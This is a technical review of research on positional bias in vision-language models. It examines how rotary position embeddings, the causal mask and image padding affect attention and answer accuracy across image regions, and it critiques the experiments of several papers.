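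The slope also depends on the dataset. All four methods have their weakest selection bias on ScienceQA, possibly because its questions are longer, more of its images are diagrams, or its images have different shapes. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues treat the average trend as independent of content, but if relevant objects tend to be low in photographs, this definition counts the effect of their location as positional bias.

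The size of the slope is compatible with long-term decay. In the favourable case, a strongly matching head gave the nearest patch about 3 times the weight of the farthest patch at the hundredth text token, which is within the measured range. The shape of the curve would be a better test. An exponential curve rises by the same factor from the top of the image to the middle as from the middle to the bottom. In the favourable case with a base of 10,000, the hundredth text token's score changes about two and a half times as much over the lower half as over the upper half. A row-by-row plot of the differences between the fitted exponential and the averaged weights could distinguish the two shapes. The value of σ alone can't, because fitting an exponential to any rising data yields some value.

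### How padding adds to the slope

LLaVA-1.5 needs a square input, so it adds blank bars to any photograph that isn't square. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that the tokens for these bars attract much more attention than their content justifies. They call these tokens attention sinks, a term for tokens that draw attention without carrying relevant information. The tokens have unusually large values in certain entries of their internal vectors, which carry over into the attention scores.

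A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels is padded to 640 by 640. With the picture in the centre, the bars at the top and bottom are each 80 pixels high, or 3 rows of patches. Together they contain 144 tokens, a quarter of the grid.

If position had no effect, padding bars of equal height would brighten the top and bottom of the map equally. When attention also rises toward the bottom of the image, the bottom bar gains more. If attention rises with a σ of 0.96, as for FastV on POPE, and padding triples the weight a token would otherwise get, the bottom bar gains more than twice as much attention from padding as the top bar. Padding therefore widens the absolute gap between the two bars but leaves their ratio unchanged. If the picture's own tokens differed only in position, a method that kept the 128 highest-ranked tokens would keep only padding, with 72 tokens from the bottom bar and 56 from the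 top.

Portrait images are padded at the sides, which would brighten both bottom corners of the attention map. A model that placed all its padding below the picture would produce a bottom-heavy map even without positional bias.

To separate these effects, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues sorted the images in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, into square, portrait and landscape. With square images, FastV still favoured tokens in the lower part of the picture. With portrait and landscape images, it often kept tokens from the padded edges. Square images have no padding, so padding can't explain the whole bias.

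When they filled the bars with the average colour, a constant value or random noise, sinks appeared in the padding. When they used a mirror image of the picture instead, the sinks moved to structured parts of the background. Blankness therefore seems to matter more than being at the edge, although filling the blank area moves the excess attention without removing it.

Their correction divides attention by the fitted curve and sets the padding's attention to zero. Afterwards, fifteen of the sixteen values of σ were negative, the lowest at −0.35, so the correction overshoots slightly. This is possibly because padding had steepened the original fit, so dividing by the curve removed too much from the rest of the image.

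Xing and colleagues and *MCA-LLaVA* averaged over POPE photographs without separating them by shape, so their maps may partly reflect padding, though the rotation should systematically affect padding only through its position. Repeating the maps with square crops would remove the uncertainty.

### Maps of other models

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *C2RoPE*, mapped attention in LLaVA-3D, which processes several views of a scene and adds depth and location information to the image tokens. Averaged over 3,000 question-answering examples, attention from the text again concentrated on a small group of image tokens at the lower right. This extends the finding in *MCA-LLaVA* to another model, but the two papers share two authors, so the result does not come from a separate team.

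Ye and colleagues also measured attention from the answer tokens. Most image tokens again received little, and even less as more views lengthened the sequence, but the very first image tokens received a lot. They explain this as another attention sink, in which the earliest tokens absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. A steady decline with distance would give these tokens the least attention, so it can't describe the whole curve. An average over a large area can hide the peak because it covers only a few tokens.

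When a model receives several views, the last view's tokens come at the end of the sequence. A preference for late tokens could therefore favour that whole view over the earlier ones. Separate attention maps for each view would be more informative than a single map that overlays them all on one grid, which would hide this effect.

Pathak and Han (2026), in *ASAP*, report that tokens at the bottom of the image receive disproportionate attention across benchmarks. In their example, a question about the number of cars in a photograph of a car park, FastV is restricted to 128 tokens and keeps the bottom of the picture but loses a third car in the distance. This shows how the bias can matter, but one photograph isn't enough to measure its size. They also report benchmark scores for FastV on InternVL 2.5, a more recent model than LLaVA-1.5, but these scores don't show where the retained tokens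 were.

None of these papers maps attention in Qwen3-VL or InternVL3, two newer families of open models, so the measured slopes may not apply to them. The earlier Qwen2-VL introduced multimodal RoPE, which indexes each patch's row and column separately, so a patch's distance from the text no longer has to follow raster order.

Many newer models also cut a large picture into tiles and encode each one separately. If a model places the tiles one after another in the token sequence, the last row of the first tile comes before the first row of the second, even when the tiles are side by side in the picture. A preference for late tokens would then appear in an attention map as a series of steps, with the last tile brightest and each tile brighter towards its own bottom edge. Plotting the whole sequence as a single raster grid would put much of that attention in the wrong place.

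## Do models answer better about objects near the bottom of the image?

LLaVA-1.5-type models tend to answer better about objects in the lower part of an image than in the upper part, though this advantage does not extend to the very bottom. In a larger test of newer models, most did slightly better at the top. Both experiments placed the same content at different positions in the image and counted correct answers. The correct answer was always yes, so some of the difference could come from position affecting how readily a model says yes.

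### One object at 144 places

Xing and colleagues ran their grey-background experiment on two models trained for it. One received the image tokens in raster order and the other in reverse order, which puts the top-left patch next to the question. If nearness to the text helps, the reversed model should do poorly where the raster model does well, and vice versa. If the vision encoder is weak at certain positions, both models should do poorly there.

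Both models were trained in LLaVA's two stages, first on captions and then on conversations about images. Because their computing power was limited, Xing and colleagues ran the second stage for 20,000 steps with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices without changing the language model's own weights. As a result, neither model is identical to the released LLaVA-1.5.

Xing and colleagues took 3,000 objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object. They pasted the objects, one at a time, at every position in a 12 by 12 grid, on a background with the average colour of a large photo collection. Each model therefore answered 432,000 questions of the form "is there a dog in this image?" The table gives the number of right answers, out of 3,000, at the left and right edges of the grid.

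| Row from the top | Raster, left edge | Raster, right edge | Reversed, left edge | Reversed, right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,013 | 1,153 | 1,226 | 1,283 |
| 2 | 1,202 | 1,226 | 1,363 | 1,331 |
| 3 | 1,360 | 1,354 | 1,425 | 1,355 |
| 4 | 1,357 | 1,447 | 1,345 | 1,399 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,366 | 1,426 | 1,315 |
| 6 | 1,425 | 1,321 | 1,379 | 1,283 |
| 7 | 1,336 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 1,272 |
| 8 | 1,312 | 1,351 | 1,224 | 1,223 |
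| 9 | 1,500 | 1,469 | 1,364 | 1,294 |
| 10 | 1,504 | 1,407 | 1,366 | 1,240 |
| 11 | 1,426 | 1,388 | 1,294 | 1,238 |
| 12 | 1,196 | 1,154 | 1,135 | 1,091 |

The raster model did worst at the top left, with 1,013 correct answers (34 per cent). Away from the edges, it reached 1,563 (52 per cent) in the tenth row. The reversed model reached 1,489 in the third row and fell to 1,091 at the bottom right. Averaged over the edge positions in the table, the raster model's accuracy rose from 42 per cent in the top four rows to 45 per cent in the middle four and 46 per cent in the bottom four, while the reversed model's fell from 45 to 44 to 42 per cent.

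Reversing the tokens reversed the slope, which is good evidence that token order affects the answers. Xing and colleagues attribute the effect to long-term decay. The effect is modest, 3 or 4 percentage points between the top and bottom thirds of the edges, and each model was trained only once. Two runs with the same token order might also differ a little, although chance would rarely produce opposite slopes.

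Some features of the grids don't fit a simple effect of distance. In the raster model, the bottom row is nearest the text, yet its scores drop almost to the level of the top row. The model gave 1,154 right answers when the object was in the bottom-right corner, next to the question, and 1,153 when it was in the top-right corner. Both models also improve abruptly between the eighth and ninth rows, by about 150 answers at the edges in the raster model and about 105 in the reversed one. Since the two models number the patches in opposite directions, this jump probably comes from something they share, such as the vision encoder or the way the pasted objects fall across patch borders.

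Subtracting the reversed model's counts from the raster model's removes what they have in common. Averaged over the two edges, the raster model gave 172 fewer right answers than the reversed model in the top row. The two models gave almost the same number in the seventh row, and the raster model gave 156 more in the ninth but only 62 more in the bottom row. The idealised score curve is steepest in the rows next to the text, so the difference should have been largest there.

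Clipping could explain the low scores in the top and bottom rows. A large object pasted at the edge may extend beyond the picture and lose part of its outline, and Xing and colleagues don't describe rescaling the objects to prevent this. Clipping would lower both models' scores in these rows and partly hide any effect of distance.

Reversing the token order also changes which patches can attend to which others under the causal mask. In the reversed model, the top-left patch can attend to the whole image and the bottom-right patch only to itself. The slope could come from this change, from the rotary embedding, or from both.

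### Better recognition or a readier yes

The object was always present, but both models answered incorrectly more often than correctly at most of the 144 positions. They were evidently biased towards answering no about a small cut-out on a grey field. A higher score at one position can therefore mean either that the model recognises the object better there or that it answers yes on less evidence.

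Psychologists separate these two possibilities by also counting the yes answers when the target is absent. If *H* is the share of yes answers when it is present and *F* the share when it is absent, a standard measure of recognition is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at 0. Suppose a model says yes to 34 per cent of the objects at the top left and to 52 per cent in the tenth row, as the raster model did. If it also said yes to 5 per cent of absent objects in the first case and to 12 per cent in the second, *d*′ would be about 1.23 both times. The model would then recognise objects equally well in both places and merely say yes more readily in one of them.

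Those two rates for absent objects are hypothetical, because Xing and colleagues asked only about the object they had pasted. They could have measured the actual rates by pasting a dog at each position and asking about a cat.

If a model were more likely to answer yes about objects near the bottom of the image, users would still face a spatial answer bias, because the answer would depend on where the object is. But this bias would need a different remedy, because increasing attention to the top of the image might produce both more correct answers about objects that are there and more false reports of objects that aren't.

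### Newer models and the top of the picture

Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a different result with a much larger test in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION, a dataset collected from the web, and placed each with eight randomly chosen images in a 3 by 3 grid, 840 pixels on each side. They asked whether any of the nine images matched the caption, and repeated the question with the matching image in each of the other eight positions, for a total of 90,000 questions.

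The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for each row of the grid, and the lowest and highest scores at a single position.

| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Lowest and highest place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 65.87, 77.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 67.97, 76.24 |
| Gemma3n-E4B | 90.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 86.75, 91.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.9 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 68.40, 71.64 |
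| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.00, 82.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 81.79, 86.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 80.00, 84.15 |

Six of the seven models score higher on average in the top row than in the bottom row, although the difference is under half a point for InternVL3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 10,000 questions per place, the sampling error of a single score is less than one point either way. Sampling error could therefore explain differences of a few tenths, but not LLaVA-v1.6's spread of almost 12 points.

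LLaVA-v1.6, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, scored 75.71, 77.75 and 71.67 from left to right in the top row. It scored lowest in the centre and the lower left, at 65.87 each. The difference between its top and bottom scores is larger than in the grey-background experiment and goes in the opposite direction.

Even within the Qwen family, the lower left was the best position for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the worst for Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhu, Bai and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL-7B is fairly steady across positions because of its multimodal RoPE. But Qwen3-VL-8B also uses a form of multimodal RoPE and varies twice as much, so separate row and column indices can't be enough to make a model answer equally well across the image.

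The larger Qwen2.5-VL models varied less than the 7-billion-parameter one, but they were also less accurate on average. The largest averaged 70 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the smallest. Zhu, Bai and colleagues suggest that large models may overfit or handle some kinds of data inefficiently.

A stricter standard for a match could also explain the low average. Every composite contains the matching picture, so the correct answer is always "yes", as in the experiment with pasted objects. Web captions often describe their pictures loosely, so a model that required a close fit would answer "no" more often and score lower. Composites of nine pictures without a match would show how often each model answers "yes" anyway. To test whether that tendency depends on position, the experimenters would also need to move a picture that nearly matches the caption through the grid.

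When Zhu, Bai and colleagues changed the resolution of the composites for Qwen2.5-VL, the positions where the model scored well or badly stayed broadly the same. The drop in scores at positions far from the text was sometimes larger at low resolution, even though the image then had fewer tokens. They attribute the uneven scores to the causal mask, not to long-term decay.

### Attention patterns in other models

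Differences between models had already led Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) to question how general the bottom-heavy pattern is. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration*, they gave three models a blank white picture, asked for a detailed description, and mapped each model's attention to the image tokens as it wrote its answer.

In LLaVA-1.5, attention rose along the raster order and was highest near the bottom right, as in the earlier maps. In mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the areas of high attention were scattered and did not follow that order. Zhu, Tao and colleagues conclude that a fixed reordering of the image tokens may not help models other than LLaVA-1.5. They show one map per model, all from the same image and prompt, and give no slope or other number for any of them.

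A blank picture has no sky at the top or furniture below, so it avoids one problem with averages over photographs. But Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that blank padding attracts attention sinks, and a white picture is entirely blank. The scattered bright spots could be sinks that would move or disappear with a real photograph, so they don't rule out an underlying slope from top to bottom.

The map of mPLUG-Owl2 is also hard to compare with the others. The model uses learned queries to condense the patches into fewer tokens before passing them to its language model, and each token can draw on the whole image. The tokens therefore aren't in raster order, and a bright spot on the map doesn't correspond to a place in the image.

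LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-v1.6, keeps the patches in spatial order. Zhu, Tao and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version, which builds on Llama 3. Llama 3's higher RoPE base should flatten the slope, so the lack of a clear rise towards the bottom fits the rotary formula. The high attention at arbitrary places needs another explanation.

Zhu, Tao and colleagues show that models differ in how they distribute attention across the image, and Zhu, Bai and colleagues show that models also differ in how their accuracy varies across it. Neither finding shows whether models answer better about the places that get more attention. Testing that would require measuring attention and accuracy on the same model. LLaVA-NeXT comes closest to allowing this comparison because it appears in both papers, but the two teams used versions with different language models.

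### Errors in ordinary photographs

Grey backgrounds and composites are unlike the pictures people usually ask about. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, divided LLaVA-1.5's image tokens into early, middle and late parts, which in raster order run from the top of the picture to the bottom. The hallucination rate was 28 per cent for the early part, 21 per cent for the middle and 15 per cent for the late part.

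The difference is in the same direction as in the grey-background experiment but much larger, at 13 percentage points compared with about 4 between the outer thirds of the raster model's edges. Photographs could widen the gap for reasons unrelated to token order. Things in the upper part of a photograph are often farther from the camera, so they look smaller and other things hide them more often. Even a model with no spatial bias would make more mistakes about them.

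The main text of the paper also doesn't explain how Li, Zhang and colleagues assigned a hallucination to a part of the token sequence. If a model overlooks a real bird, the error has a location, but if it invents a chair, the error doesn't belong to any patch. One could assign such an error to the patches that received most attention when the model wrote "chair", but then the count would reflect the attention map as well as the answers. The three rates add up to 64 per cent, so they can't be shares of all hallucinations and are presumably separate error rates for each part.

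Li, Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that shrinks the gaps between the position indices of image tokens. With it, the rates became 11, 13 and 10 per cent, which they take as a sign that the rotary embedding caused the imbalance. But their full method also changes how the model chooses its words, and the paper labels the corrected row only as its own method, so this second component may have contributed. The rate for the late part also fell by a third, although those tokens were already close to the text, so the method must do more than restore a balance between top and bottom.

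### Left before right

Some models show a strong horizontal preference in a different behaviour, the order in which they describe objects. Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, placed pictures of two objects side by side and asked models to describe them. They showed each of 50 pairs in both arrangements so that a more striking object couldn't produce the effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97 of 100 cases.

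English runs from left to right, so the order might come from the reading direction of the training text. To check this, Chaudhary and colleagues gave the same task to AIN, a model fine-tuned for Arabic, which runs from right to left. It also began with the left picture in 97 per cent of cases. They infer that reading direction is not the main cause, but concede that AIN is an existing model with Arabic training added later. Only a model trained on right-to-left languages from the start would give a clear answer. The request they quote is also in English, which is unlikely to prompt a right-to-left order.

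Training data could still be responsible. Chaudhary and colleagues read the instructions given to the people who described images for two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found no rule to start on the left. They may have started there anyway, and checking the order in which their descriptions mention objects would show whether they did.

The paper's abstract applies the 97 per cent figure to models in general, although only these two models received the neutral request. In a different test, Chaudhary and colleagues asked seven models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B but not AIN, for one description from left to right and another from right to left, and compared their lengths. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average when asked to go from left to right, and InternVL3-8B wrote 394 more. For GPT-5 Nano, the difference was only 3 characters.

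These lengths show which request produced more text, but not which picture the model wrote more about. They also depend heavily on the wording of the request and the kind of images. When Chaudhary and colleagues asked for a labelled description of each picture, InternVL2-8B's difference shrank to 34 characters. With pairs of screenshots full of text, GPT-5 Nano wrote 180 fewer characters when asked to go from left to right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often ignored the instruction to start on the right and began with the left screenshot.

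The experiment gives no evidence for or against a preference for the bottom, because it had no pictures stacked one above the other, and starting on the left doesn't mean answering better about the left. But the models' tendency to start on the left suggests that they don't simply favour the nearest tokens, since in raster order the left picture's tokens are slightly farther from the text than the right one's.

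### Sources of the disagreement

Some of the disagreement must come from the models. In the 3 by 3 experiment, every model received the same composites and questions, so the task and the pictures can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed opposite patterns. Only the model changed between the maps for the blank white picture, so any differences between those maps must also come from the models.

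The contrast between Xing and colleagues' raster model and LLaVA-v1.6 is harder to interpret because the model, the task and the pictures all differ. Neither team ran its experiment on the other's model. Zhu, Bai and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with their own correction, but they report only its POPE scores.

Unlike its predecessor, LLaVA-v1.6 encodes a large square image once as a reduced overview and again as four tiles, two above and two below. The borders between the tiles run through the middle of the composite grid and cut the central picture into four pieces, which may explain its low score. But the lower-left picture lies within a single tile and scored just as low, while the top middle picture, which a border cuts in half, scored highest.

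The tasks also differ in that one requires the model to recognise a single small object pasted on an empty background, while the other requires it to compare a whole sentence with nine pictures. The caption task has a longer prompt, which includes the caption and an instruction about the form of the answer, so the last text token is farther from the image. That distance could weaken a preference for the bottom of the image, but it could not by itself create a preference for the top.

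The size of the grid affects what each experiment can detect. In the raster model, the average over the two edges rises from 36 per cent in the first row to 47 per cent in the fourth. A 3 by 3 grid merges those rows into one score, and Zhu, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their grid may miss such finer variation. If a model were weak along the border of the picture, the top and bottom rows would both score lower.

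Finally, each composite contains eight other pictures that draw attention away from the matching one, while the grey background contains none. RoPE reduces the advantage of a match as distance grows, at least in the idealised case, so a model with a single position index per token should lose more at the top of a composite than at the top of a grey background. But LLaVA-v1.6 did 6 points better in the top row than in the bottom one.

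## Is the rotary embedding the cause?

The rotary embedding very probably causes the attention slope in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5. It is much less certain whether the embedding also causes the differences in answers. A patch's distance from the text and the number of patches it can attend to both follow raster order, so an experiment that changes one often changes the other. Some newer models also answer best for image positions that neither factor would predict.

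### What each cause would predict

The table lists five possible causes of a preference for the bottom of the image, each with a change that should weaken or reverse the preference if that cause is responsible.

| Possible cause | Where the preference should appear | Change that should weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embedding | In any layer, including the first | Equal or reversed position indices |
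| Causal mask | From the second layer on | Letting image tokens attend in both directions |
| Recency habit learned from text | In any layer where tokens carry signs of their order | Training on a different order |
| Attention sinks and padding | Around blank areas, at the top as well as the bottom | Square images without blank areas |
| Layout of photographs | Wherever objects usually are | Turning the photographs upside down |

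Zhao, Yuan and colleagues favour two explanations for the spatial bias: padding and the language model's preference for recent tokens. They argue that the model learns this preference by training on sequential text to predict the next token, and that changing the position encoding can't remove it completely. They also cite an earlier study in which weakening or removing RoPE's influence reduced the preference.

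RoPE and a learned preference for recent tokens can both be part of the explanation, because a model must be able to tell which tokens are recent in order to prefer them. In the first layer, it can tell only from RoPE's rotation and any trace of position that the vision encoder has left in the patches' vectors. Training aligns queries with keys, and the rotation makes the resulting attention scores fall with distance. In deeper layers, the causal mask also provides information about position, because a patch that has attended to 500 others ends up with a different vector from one that has attended to 5. A preference for recent tokens could therefore survive there without RoPE.

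### How the causal mask could favour either end of the image

Late patches can gather context from earlier ones, so their vectors may describe more of the image and be more useful for text tokens to attend to. On the other hand, more tokens can attend to an early patch, so its content can reach the text through more intermediate tokens.

A simplified model shows how much these extra routes could matter. Suppose every token gives equal weight to itself and to all earlier tokens, and each layer averages a token's old vector with the output of its attention. After two layers, the share of patch *j* in the vector of the first question token, which is token *n* = 577, is

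$$\text{share}_j = \frac{1}{4n}\left(2 + \sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}\right)$$

The 2 stands for the routes on which attention carries the patch's content in only one of the two layers. The sum stands for the routes on which attention carries the content in both layers, first to token *i* and then to the text. The bracket is 8.9 for the top-left patch and 2.0 for the bottom-right one, so the top-left patch has about 4.5 times as much influence on the question token. More layers would increase the difference.

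Every text-to-image attention weight in this model is 1/577. The mask could therefore make answers depend more on the top of the image without this showing in an attention map. Real heads attend far less evenly, so the figures are only an illustration, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* also concludes that masking over several layers increases the influence of early tokens.

With the same mask, a model could favour either end of the image, depending on whether it makes more use of the richer vectors of late patches or the extra routes from early ones.

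### Removing the rotation

The first-layer maps by Xing and colleagues rule out more of the causes in the table than any other experiment on LLaVA-1.5. The mask has not yet affected the image tokens in that layer. The slope disappears without the rotation, but it should remain if the layout of photographs, padding or traces of position from the vision encoder were enough to produce it. The paper shows the two maps as pictures without a measured slope, so layout or padding could still contribute slightly.

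Removing the rotation from a deeper layer would be harder to interpret. If a researcher computes the sixteenth layer's attention scores without RoPE, the tokens have still passed through fifteen layers that used it. Any remaining slope could come from the mask or from those earlier rotations. If the slope disappeared, that wouldn't be conclusive either, because training fitted the layer's queries and keys to work with the rotation.

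The same problem affects methods that leave RoPE out only when they score image tokens for pruning. The scores no longer depend directly on distance, but the vectors used to compute them come from a model that learned to use RoPE and applied it in every earlier layer. If pruning improves with these scores, that shows the rotation made the ranking worse, but not what a model trained without RoPE would attend to. Such a model could still learn a preference for recent tokens from the causal mask.

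### Reversing the patches

In the grey-background experiment, reversing the patches reversed the slope in accuracy. The implication for RoPE depends on whether Xing and colleagues reversed the tokens themselves or only their position indices, which they don't specify. They write the reversed sequence as *V*, *V* − 1, …, 1, followed by the text, which suggests that they reversed the tokens. The mask would then have reversed as well. But they call the change a position alignment strategy and describe only its effect on relative distances, so they may have reversed only the indices. They don't mention the mask in this experiment, though they set out a new one for the remedy they propose later in the paper.

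If the experiment changed only the indices, it tests RoPE alone. If it moved the tokens, the cause could be RoPE, the mask or both. Training four models, one for each combination of token order and index order, would separate the effects of RoPE and the mask.

Even if the mask did reverse, it is an unlikely explanation for this result, which RoPE explains more easily. A pasted object consists of roughly the same patches in the same order wherever it is, and everything around it is grey. Placing it late in the sequence only lets its patches attend to more background, while placing it early lets more of the later patches pick up information about it. The mask should therefore help with objects near the start, if it helps at all, but both models generally did better with objects nearer the end.

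The reversal can't distinguish a decay built into RoPE from a learned recency bias that acts through RoPE, because both make the model attend more to the patches nearest the text.

### One experiment, two explanations

The strongest case for RoPE as the cause comes from the 3 by 3 experiment, which moved a matching picture among eight others. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), who ran it, traced the uneven scores to the language model's position embeddings in *From Bias to Balance*. A later version of the paper, *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, attributes them to the model's causal mask instead.

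Both versions reject long-term decay as the explanation because accuracy doesn't follow the distance from the text. Two of the models that show this appear only in the first version. The 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT averaged 72 per cent in the top row, 64 in the middle and 59 at the bottom, so it did best in the row farthest from the text. Zhu, Tao and colleagues had found that a LLaVA-NeXT model of this size spread its attention in a scattered pattern over a blank white picture. Gemma 3 scored about 82 per cent in both the top and bottom rows, but 84 in the left column and 78 in the right.

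These scores are evidence against steady decay and, equally, against a simple effect of the mask. In LLaVA-1.5, patch number *k* is 577 − *k* steps from the first question token and can attend to *k* patches, itself included. The two numbers add up to 577, so accuracy that doesn't follow one can't follow the other. The same link holds in any model that numbers its tokens consecutively and applies the causal mask to image tokens as well as text. Gemma 3 applies the mask only to text and lets the patches of an image attend to one another in both directions, so the mask can't explain why the model does best in the left column. Distance doesn't explain this well either, since it differs much more between rows than between columns.

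LLaVA-NeXT's bias toward the top of the image fits the version of the mask effect in which early patches have more influence. But Zhu, Bai and colleagues don't test their explanation, which would require deriving a pattern from the mask and comparing it with the scores.

#### The resolution test

The later version also reports that the pattern in Qwen2.5-VL stayed much the same when the resolution changed, and presents this as evidence against decay. A higher-resolution image has more tokens, so its farthest patch is farther from the text, and decay should have made the scores more uneven. The mask explains the result somewhat better, since a patch halfway down the image can attend to the upper half at any resolution.

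The test provides little evidence about RoPE in models like LLaVA-1.5, however, because Qwen2.5-VL uses multimodal RoPE. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that across an image 36 tokens wide, the width index changes no rotation angle by more than 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree. Even at several times that width, the rotation could hardly produce a horizontal slope. The height index controls pairs that rotate faster, so the test is more informative about rows than columns.

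#### Tests of the vision encoder

Zhu, Bai and colleagues first tried to rule out the earlier stages of the model as the cause. They chose 20 matching pictures for each of the nine positions, divided every composite into 400 regions, and painted one region white at a time. After each change, they measured how much the model's score for its original answer shifted. The score shifted most when the painted region was part of the matching picture, wherever that picture was in the composite.

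They conclude that the vision encoder perceives all positions reliably. But the score comes from the language model, so the test measures the encoder and the language model together. It shows that the whole model can locate the matching picture in every position, but the model might still use the picture less well in some positions. With only 20 pictures per position, the test would also miss small differences between positions.

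In a second test, they pasted each of 1,000 pictures on a white background in each of the nine positions. They then measured the cosine similarity between the image features after the projector and the embedding of the picture's caption. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when at right angles. The similarity barely changed with position in any of the five models.

This result makes it less likely that the encoder, which runs before the language model, is badly uneven. But a stable cosine is a coarse measure, because two sets of features can be equally similar to a caption and still differ in ways that affect the language model. The test also used a white background without the eight distracting pictures. And if the encoder is not the cause, the cause could still be any part of the language model, including its position embeddings, its mask and any biases it has learned.

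#### What the first version found when it changed the indices

*From Bias to Balance* tested RoPE more directly. Zhu, Bai and colleagues gave every image token the same position index without retraining the models or changing the token order. This left the mask unchanged, so if the mask caused the uneven scores, they should have remained uneven.

In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy across the nine positions ranged from 55 to 78 per cent before the change and from 96.1 to 96.6 per cent afterwards. The first version presents this as confirmation that position embeddings were the root cause of the problem.

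The yes-or-no design undermines that conclusion, because a model that always answered yes would score 100 per cent in every position. Giving 576 or more tokens the same index is a drastic change for a model never trained that way, and it may simply have made LLaVA-NeXT answer yes to nearly everything. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same change lowered average accuracy from 82.5 to 81.3 per cent and made scores slightly less even across positions.

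Between the two versions, the team replaced the explanation and the remedy. The later version drops LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 and adds Gemma 3n, InternVL3, Qwen3-VL and a larger Qwen2.5-VL. The scores for LLaVA-v1.6 and the two smaller Qwen2.5-VL models are the same in both versions, so new data on these models can't have prompted the change. The later POPE comparison includes Xing and colleagues' method but not the equal indices. If the mask is the cause, LLaVA-NeXT's even scores need some other explanation, such as the model's readiness to answer yes.

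#### Whether a remedy can identify the cause

The new remedy, AGCI, computes a summary of the whole image from its tokens and mixes it into each token. If the mask kept early patches from receiving information about the rest of the image, this summary would provide it.

But adding the summary should help whatever the cause. If RoPE made the text attend too little to the top of the image, the patches at the bottom would now carry some information about the top, so the imbalance would do less damage. The same would be true if a learned bias or an attention sink skewed attention. One could test the mask itself by letting image tokens attend to one another in both directions while leaving their indices unchanged.

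Zhu, Bai and colleagues support AGCI with a short proof about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Write *v* for an original image token, *v*′ for the token after mixing, *g* for the summary and *r* for the vector from which the model predicts its answer. If the original token can be recovered from the mixed one and the summary, then

$$I(v', g;\, r) \;\ge\; I(v;\, r)$$

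The mixed token and the summary together contain at least as much information about the prediction vector as the original token. The proof doesn't use the causal mask, so it can't show that the mask was the cause. It also treats *r* as fixed, although changing the image tokens would change *r*.

The measured gains don't establish the cause either. On POPE, AGCI raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points in Gemma 3n, LLaVA-v1.6, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and by 2.5 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. Average F1 fell by 0.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All five models had received extra training on 10,000 examples, and the paper describes no control that received the same training without AGCI, so gains of a few tenths of a point could come from the training alone.

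LLaVA-1.5 appears to gain much more, from 81.4 to 87.0 per cent. The team trained the model from scratch with AGCI and compared it with a baseline score that Xing and colleagues had taken from another paper. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues list a POPE score of 85.9 for the released 7-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may reflect differences in how the two teams ran or scored the benchmark.

### Mirroring position codes while the picture stays the same

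Cui and colleagues considered three possible sources of a model's ability to tell left from right: the appearance of the patches, the position code in the vision encoder, and the indices and order of the image tokens in the language model. Mirroring the image itself changes all three, so they left the pixels alone and mirrored one kind of position information at a time. For example, a patch in the leftmost column received the code of the rightmost.

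The main benchmark, CV-Bench, has 383 questions about whether one object is left or right of another and 267 about whether one is above or below another. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed under each edit, counting only questions the model answered correctly for both the original picture and its real mirror image.

| Model | Left–right, encoder columns mirrored | Left–right, language-model column indices mirrored | Up–down, encoder rows mirrored | Up–down, language-model row indices mirrored |
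|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.3 | 0.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4 | 0.3 | 51.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.9 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.5 | 2.5 | 69.8 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 95.5 | 1.2 | 48.1 | 3.1 |

Mirroring the encoder's columns reversed most left–right answers. Some of these reversals come from disruption, since any change to a two-option answer reverses it. Shifting the columns by half the picture's width doesn't mirror them, but it still changed 78 to 84 per cent of the answers in the four models where Cui and colleagues tried it. To look for an effect of direction, they shuffled the columns at random and located the two objects in each picture. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher for shuffles that reversed the order of the objects than for shuffles that kept it.

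What'sUp is a stricter test because it has four options, so a confused model could also answer "on" or "under". Mirroring the encoder's columns reversed 72 to 95 per cent of the eligible left–right answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect on CV-Bench came mainly from the encoder's last layer, one of four in which every patch can attend to the whole image.

#### Separating indices from token order

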